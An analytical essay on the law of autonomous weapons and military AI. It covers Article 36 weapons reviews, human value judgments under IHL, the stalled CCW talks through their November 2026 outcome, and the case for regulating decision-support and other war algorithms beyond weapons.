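A reviewer could work through all sixteen elements and still not know whether to approve the munition, because the list sets no threshold for approval. Two governments could therefore consider the same evidence and reach opposite decisions. One reader of Lewis's post asked whether software that recommends targets must match a careful human or do better. In a companion post for the ICRC, Netta Goussac found no clear answer in IHL on the minimum level of predictability and reliability. Lewis's caveats partly address this problem, since he offered the elements as matters to consider and did not claim to supply standards. Reviewers can still use the list to decide what evidence to demand, and a government can turn an element such as reconstructability into a design requirement before anyone builds the weapon.

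Buchan warns that good test results may be "more luck than judgement" if nobody can explain why a system distinguishes combatants from civilians. An enemy might also alter a school bus so that the software classifies it as a military transport. Buchan would require technical experts to convince reviewers that a system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they cannot, reviewers may have to limit the system to defensive tasks or stable environments, require direct human control, or reject it.

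Few governments are known to conduct reviews. Goussac counted fewer than 20 with formal procedures, although more than 100 had developed or acquired weapons in the previous year, and Buchan's 2026 figure is also below 20. Most reviews are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether a government considered any of Lewis's elements. Australia has published a guide to its procedure, and France has proposed that states exchange information about theirs. Such openness may improve existing reviews, but it doesn't make other states start conducting them.

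Software that changes after approval is harder to review. Goussac argued that if a system learns from its surroundings and alters how it works, deployment in effect invalidates the earlier review. Australia plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their lives. Buchan thinks a new review is legally required only after a material change, such as turning a program that defends a network into one that pursues attackers into their own networks. Making a drone lighter to save fuel would not count as material.

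Buchan's test is less burdensome, but it requires someone to notice that a change is material. Lewis's elements on monitoring and additional review help with this. After each update to the munition's model, the army could run it on the same test footage and order a new review if the people it flagged differed noticeably from those flagged before. That would catch many changes, though not those that appear only in conditions missing from the footage.

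The war in Ukraine makes this a practical problem. Military units there can buy equipment directly with money from state or local budgets, according to CSIS's *How Ukraine Rebuilt Its Military Acquisition System Around Commercial Technology*. A unit could buy munitions from a small workshop and receive new software every week without a review office in the capital knowing. Buchan accepts that a commander with a legal adviser may conduct a review, but doubts that they would have the technical knowledge to assess complex AI.

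Legal advisers, military practitioners and technical experts discussed these difficulties at the ICRC's meeting in Kyiv on 15 April 2026. HLS PILAC reports that they considered what happens to legal review when non-traditional developers take a larger role and systems receive continual updates. Lewis argued that humans exercising "sufficient cognitive agency" must continue to carry out IHL obligations when they use AI. He wanted states to spell out how they maintain this "condition of legality" in practice for each obligation, and he introduced a structured tool he was developing for the purpose. His position was firmer than in 2019, when he declined to say whether the law required attention to any item on his list.

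### May a machine make the value judgments?

The element that reserves value judgments to humans is the most contested. The 2016 report by HLS PILAC gives four examples of such judgments in IHL:

- whether there is doubt about a person's civilian status;
- whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage;
- whether an act betrays an enemy's confidence in the protection of the law, as when a soldier pretends to surrender in order to attack (a form of perfidy);
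- whether the necessities of war "imperatively" demand the destruction of civilian property.

The 2019 element concerns who should make these judgments, so it would still matter if algorithms became capable of them.

Heller, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), argues that critics exaggerate how much human understanding IHL needs. Applying the principle of distinction often means recognising uniforms, raised hands or the act of firing a gun, whatever the person intends. Perfidy has deceived human soldiers for centuries, and a machine could wait to see whether the enemy reached for a weapon because it has no life to protect.

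Heller concedes that machines have difficulty estimating military advantage and comparing it with civilian harm, but doubts that soldiers do this any better. Heller also accepts that a human can better recognize that children with realistic toy guns are playing, but a frightened recruit who has not slept for 36 hours may well shoot them anyway.

That comparison is the right way to predict which weapon will kill fewer civilians. It does not show that the law allows a machine to make the judgment, because people can still hold a duty even if they perform it badly. Heller also argues that autonomous weapons do not decide anything and only carry out rules that humans have programmed. On that view, a human can make the value judgment in advance. This could work for doubt, if the developers choose a cautious threshold and include an "unclear" label. It works less well for excessive harm, because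 a family may walk into the street after the launch.

Putting a human back in charge at the last moment is not a complete solution. Heller cites research showing that neither expertise nor warnings protect operators from automation bias. HCSS (2025), a think tank in The Hague, argues that decision-support systems, because they rely on quantification, distance human judgment from proportionality assessments.

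Heller would replace real-time control with "meaningful human certification", a term from the engineer M.L. Cummings. Before combat, people would choose a lawful target or class of targets and verify that the weapon could complete the mission at least as well as human soldiers. This would supply the pass mark that Lewis's list lacks. It would also make pre-use review much more important, although few states are known to conduct one.

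In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) defend human control even assuming that machines obey IHL better than people do. They point out that IHL permits attacks on lawful targets but never requires them. In the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell declined to shoot an enemy soldier who was running along a trench holding up his trousers, though the shot would have been lawful. An autonomous munition would attack every such man.

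They acknowledge that a dramatic reduction in suffering might outweigh their argument, and that the argument would be weaker if designers could build similar restraint into machines. They also see an important difference between autonomous weapons and software that only advises a human, who can still decline to attack.

None of the four judgments covers this reason for keeping humans involved, because IHL does not require anyone to consider mercy towards a lawful target. It is also hard to use in an Article 36 review, which tests legality, not ethics. Shany and Shereshevsky find some legal support in the Martens clause, an old treaty provision that invokes humanity and public conscience where no specific rule applies, and more in human rights law. Buchan treats the clause only as an aid to interpreting other rules. A reviewer who agreed with Buchan would need another legal basis for requiring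 human control. Without one, the reviewer would have to approve a munition that complied with every rule, even if it never spared anyone it could lawfully kill.

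## The stalled weapons talks and the case for looking beyond weapons

Governments also disagree about how much control humans must keep over weapons, and have debated the question in Geneva since 2014. They meet under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework treaty to which the 128 parties can add protocols on particular weapons. They have added five, including one that bans permanently blinding lasers. According to HLS PILAC, the talks were originally meant to produce another protocol banning fully autonomous weapons, but no such protocol exists. Lewis has written about why the talks stalled, and has argued that a debate about weapons leaves out much of what armed forces do with software.

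### Meaningful human control

The talks began as informal meetings of experts. In 2016 the parties created a Group of Governmental Experts, and in 2019 they endorsed eleven guiding principles that the group had affirmed. One of these is that IHL "continues to apply fully to all weapons systems". The group works by consensus, so any member can block a decision.

Much of the argument has been about the phrase "meaningful human control". About two dozen states had endorsed it by 2016 without defining it. Austria, Brazil and Chile later called for a treaty that would require such control over the "critical functions" of autonomous weapons, which usually means selecting and attacking targets. The United States has preferred the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment".

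Two governments can both endorse meaningful human control and want incompatible rules, because the phrase can mean quite different things. Suppose one operator must approve every target a drone identifies but has two seconds for each. Another officer can't intervene after launch, but has confined the drone to twenty minutes over a stretch of sea where patrols have found no civilian ships. The officer has a much better idea of what the drone will hit, even though the operator has the final say on each strike. A treaty that required human approval of each target would allow the first arrangement and forbid the second, while one that required limits on area, duration and type of target might do the opposite.

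### Why the talks stalled

In 2016 HLS PILAC examined whether states' positions showed a customary rule specific to autonomous weapons and found none yet. States that wanted such a rule would probably have to negotiate one, and HLS PILAC gave reasons to expect difficulty. Many governments lacked technical knowledge, and states did not want to share closely held military technology. They had no agreed definition of an autonomous weapon. They also couldn't tell who would gain most from such weapons or how long the advantage would last. HLS PILAC thought the effort might fare no better than earlier attempts to regulate cyber warfare, although states had engaged more with autonomous weapons than they had with cyber warfare in its early days.

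Lewis returned to the problem in an article for the law website Just Security, *An Enduring Impasse on Autonomous Weapons* (2020). He sorted states into roughly three groups:

- The United States, Russia and a handful of others said that existing law mostly suffices. They argued that limited autonomy could even improve compliance with it, a view that Australia and Israel shared.
- Dozens of states wanted new law. They often argued that letting machines kill without sufficient human oversight is unethical and should be illegal.
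- A sizeable middle group wanted more detailed discussion but was not yet pressing for a treaty. Some of its members feared that stubbornness in the first group would drive the second to start a separate process outside the CCW.

Lewis traced the impasse to two disagreements. One was about definitions, including whether states had to agree on a definition before taking any other step. The other was about what international law already permits, requires and prohibits, and so whether that law is good enough. He thought the most important question was whether to develop a concept such as meaningful human control, because the answer affects the rules on attacks, the legal review of weapons and responsibility for violations.

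Within the first group, Russia made a broad humanitarian argument, claiming that its highly autonomous systems protect civilians by removing "human-caused risks", such as mistakes that stem from an operator's mental state. The United States gave more specific examples, including munitions that destroy themselves after a set time and software that picks out objects in imagery to make troops more aware of civilians. Opponents questioned whether anyone could verify such benefits. Military secrecy makes that a good reply to the broader claims, but it is a weaker reply to the example of a self-destruct timer, whose value to civilians is fairly obvious and which does not depend on a machine choosing the target.

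Russia did not attend the September 2020 session that prompted the article. Chile's delegate said "the bear that's not in the room needs to be in the room". Lewis explained why other governments might worry. If Russia withdrew, countries with advanced technology might refuse limits that did not bind Russia. If the process collapsed, some states might move to another forum, but he doubted all the others would follow, which matters because IHL aims to be universal. By 2022 he thought enough states might be willing to pursue legal reform, perhaps outside the CCW.

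### The decision of November 2026

The CCW's 2021 review conference ended without a conclusive agreement (Klare, *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*, 2022). The expert group completed its latest three-year mandate on 5 September 2026. By then, 76 states supported negotiations on binding rules, including 70 CCW parties, a majority of the membership (Human Rights Watch, *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing*, 2026).

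The group's final report includes a characterisation of lethal autonomous weapons and affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment. But Russia, the United States and some other states weakened the text. The final version drops references to design and development, ethics, and international law other than IHL. It also drops references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. These deletions matter for the kind of control Lewis has in mind, because a person who can't predict or explain what a weapon does may control it only to the extent of being able to press a button.

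The parties then met for a review conference in November. A clear majority initially backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Magnus Løvold, a critic of the outcome, described how the text changed. According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, the main versions on the last day and night were:

1. A "framework protocol" that would mostly specify and codify existing law and develop further rules "where appropriate".
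2. An ordinary protocol.
3. An instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, presumed to be a protocol.
4. The same instrument without that presumption.
5. At about 2:00 on 21 November, an agreement to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
6. By 3:30, an agreement to "elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions. Russia had reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate".

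The work is to take two years. The conference president, Julien Thoni, said the work should establish which weapons IHL forbids and which states can regulate, according to The New Indian Express's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The parties left open whether the instrument will be binding, and any of them can still block it.

Lewis's diagnosis has held up well, although one of his two causes, disagreement about definitions, now looks less important. It did not stop the experts from adopting a characterisation in September. The dispute about existing and new law continued almost unchanged into November, when delegates argued over whether an instrument should "clarify" and "codify" the law or add to it. The growth in support for negotiations also suggests that part of the middle group has moved towards a treaty, though that shift was not enough under a consensus rule.

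Løvold concludes that states which want strong rules must now pursue them outside the CCW. Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren't Waiting* identifies regional forums and the UN General Assembly as alternatives. Governments have already negotiated treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions outside the CCW, though neither the United States nor Russia has joined either one. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could bind many armies and stigmatise some weapons, but it would produce the split that worried the middle group in 2020. States that want a treaty have to weigh that split against the alternative, which may be a universal text with little in it.

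### The argument for a wider frame

HLS PILAC made the case for looking beyond weapons in 2016, before the expert group existed, so the case does not depend on the failure of the talks. Lewis repeated it in his later work. The case has four premises, the third of which is mostly implicit.

The first premise is that the technology is modular and dual-use. Suppose an army buys software that recognises trucks in drone footage to track its own convoys. Engineers could connect the same software to an armed drone and use it to find enemy trucks. A treaty on the drone would not cover the software until someone connected the two, and an inspector who saw them separately might find nothing wrong. For this reason, HLS PILAC warned that focusing on weapons alone "might thwart attempts at regulation".

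This premise supports less than HLS PILAC suggests. The Chemical Weapons Convention handles dual-use materials by defining chemical weapons largely according to purpose, so a factory may use a toxic chemical for industry but not for war. States could likewise prohibit certain uses of recognition software in weapons without restricting its other uses. Such a rule could still be useful, though modularity makes it harder to verify.

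The second premise is that the same methods serve many functions in war. HLS PILAC cited five goals that the Defense Science Board, an advisory body to the US Defense Department, had set for military autonomy in 2016:

- generating strategic options from social media and other massive data;
- sending out swarms of cheap autonomous craft;
- detecting intrusions through networked commercial sensors and devices;
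- making vehicles resilient to cyberattack;
- planning and replanning air operations continuously.

Only the swarms resemble the weapons under discussion in Geneva. Lewis wrote about detention, maritime and legal uses of AI in 2020. According to Harvard Law School, he told the diplomats at the 2025 workshop about another use, software that predicts where humanitarian organisations should send resources.

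To show why lawyers should care about these functions, the argument also needs the premise that errors in them can cause serious harm that IHL seeks to prevent. The internment example shows this for detention. The premise is also plausible for legal advice. A program that drafts proportionality assessments for planned strikes might consistently underestimate how many people are at home at night, and a busy legal adviser might approve hundreds of strikes based on its drafts. Although the program neither selects targets nor fires weapons, its error could kill more people than a defect in a single type of drone. The premise is weaker for logistics. A bad schedule for spare parts mainly affects the army itself, though a bad schedule for food or medicine in occupied territory could harm civilians.

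The last premise is that a weapons-only forum leaves such uses out. This is largely true of the CCW talks, whose mandate concerns lethal autonomous weapons. The talks may even leave out software that proposes people to kill, as long as a human approves each proposal, because such software does not fit the usual description of an autonomous weapon.

Together, the premises support examining all these uses and deciding which need rules. They do not show that a treaty on autonomous weapons is a mistake, and HLS PILAC did not claim that they do.

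### Decision support as a test

The best evidence so far for the wider approach comes from AI decision-support systems, which are programs that process information and rank or recommend options for a person to choose from. The Asser Institute's *DILEMA 2023 Conference materials* (2023) noted that, after years of debate about weapons, such systems had also begun to receive attention for their use in intelligence, surveillance, risk assessment, detention and target identification. Since then, much of the legal controversy about AI in war has concerned two of these systems, Lavender and Gospel, and the American use of AI in Iran raises similar questions. Someone who followed only the debate on autonomous weapons in 2016 would have been poorly prepared for either.

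This only partly vindicates Lewis. Lavender, Gospel and the American systems all help armed forces decide whom or what to attack, so a forum could include them by widening its subject from autonomous weapons to targeting. Campaigners have already moved in that direction. After the November decision, the director of the coalition Stop Killer Robots warned about "AI in the targeting cycle". Detention, relief and legal advice have had much less attention. There is also less public evidence of harm from software in those areas, perhaps because the harm is rare or because few people are looking for it.

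### Is the category too broad?

One objection is that war algorithms are too varied to regulate sensibly as a single category. A gun that shoots down missiles needs limits on where and when it may fire, whereas a score used in detention decisions needs a review board and evidence about the individual. A rule general enough to cover both would require little more than general caution.

Lewis can largely accept this, since he does not propose a single rule. IHL already has separate rules for attacks, detention and relief, and lawyers could work out what each requires when software is involved. The method of regulation can also differ. The law professor Mark Klamberg distinguishes three methods in a paper summarised in The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Wartime Artificial Intelligence* (2024): using existing IHL, adding AI-specific rules to it, or creating a new system. A government could use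 existing IHL for logistics and add AI-specific rules for targeting.

The objection is stronger if governments adopt the broad label. HCSS's *The International Law Implications of Emerging Terminology for AI in the Military* (2025) warns that new terms have consequences when states use them to interpret or justify compliance with their obligations. It gives the example of "pre-emptive self-defence" and similar phrases that entered counterterrorism policy after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A ministry could announce that all its war algorithms meet mild general principles and then treat that as an answer to questions about a particular strike. Legal standards should therefore be specific to each function.

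### Would a wider agenda delay urgent rules?

The other objection is that adding topics could delay limits on autonomous weapons, which are already in use. Under a consensus rule, each new topic gives states another chance to block progress. A state that wanted to avoid limits on its drones could insist on first defining humanitarian software.

The narrow agenda has not produced quick results either, as supporters of a wider one might point out, but that doesn't show that adding topics would be harmless. It would be better to discuss the other uses somewhere else, as governments have begun to do. In Resolution 79/239 of December 2024, the UN General Assembly affirmed that international law applies to AI in the military domain throughout its life cycle. It also asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views on military AI, focusing specifically on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons.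 The resolution is not binding, but it covered almost exactly the uses that Lewis said were missing, and it left the CCW talks unchanged.

A second forum is REAIM, a series of international summits on responsible military AI that began in The Hague in 2023. An expert commission that informs its work reported in September 2025. According to *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, published by the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, the commission's recommendations included keeping humans responsible from design to use, banning AI from authorising nuclear strikes, and setting up a permanent dialogue among states. The United States has meanwhile made the rapid adoption of military AI a priority.

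The United States and China declined to sign the 2026 summit's declaration. Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* reports that the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called governments' position a "prisoner's dilemma". Each government might be better off if all accepted limits, but fears that an enemy will exploit its restraint. In 2016, HLS PILAC had seen uncertainty about military advantage as an obstacle. The same obstacle affects a forum with a broad subject and non-binding texts, so widening the discussion does not remove it.

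The ICRC has addressed the narrow and broad questions together. In *ICRC president* (2026), a statement to the UN Security Council three days after the Geneva decision, Mirjana Spoljaric argued that no "weapon, technology or method of war" should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control. This principle covers autonomous weapons and decision support for attacks, but not obviously detention or relief, which lie outside the conduct of hostilities.

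### Three pathways that need no consensus

In his 2020 commentary on war algorithms, Lewis turned from what states might agree on to what each can do alone. He set out three pathways, addressed to states, international organisations and armed groups.

The first is to form positions on key legal issues and state them publicly. A government could declare that, in its view, IHL forbids an army to intern a civilian on the basis of a risk score alone. Other governments could then agree or object, and the army's lawyers could cite the statement to a commander who wanted to move faster. The consultation under Resolution 79/239 gave every UN member a chance to publish such a position.

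The second is to take measures to govern one's own conduct. The same government could order a detention program that hides the score until the officer has read the file and recorded a provisional view. Legal reviews are another such measure, and *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* argues that reviewers of AI used in targeting must test it against targeting law as well as the rules on weapons.

The third is to take steps concerning the behaviour of others. If the government supplied the program to an ally, it could make further updates conditional on regular audits of the ally's internment decisions, and stop the updates if the audits revealed unlawful detention. The Geneva Conventions provide a legal basis for this, because their parties undertake to respect the Conventions and to "ensure respect" for them. An aid organisation could similarly refuse to give its registration data to an army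 that might use it to score detainees.

Lewis considers each pathway arguably necessary and none sufficient. In this example, publishing the government's position changes nothing for detainees if it still buys a program that generates arrest lists. If it designs a careful program in secret, other states learn nothing from it about what the law requires.

The pathways could also affect customary law. If many governments said that a human must weigh individual evidence before internment, and acted accordingly, they could strengthen the case for such a rule without a conference in Geneva. But public positions can also entrench disagreement. A state that persistently objects while a customary rule is forming is generally not bound by it, so the United States or Russia could exempt itself from a new rule on autonomous weapons.

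Voluntary restraint also faces Brekelmans's dilemma, but more for some uses than others. An army that delays each drone strike for a human check may lose drones or soldiers to a faster enemy. It loses very little by making an officer read a file before interning a shopkeeper, or by keeping a record of how a program allocated food. The pathways therefore seem more promising for the uses outside weapons that Lewis wanted governments to notice than for the weapons that have occupied the CCW talks.
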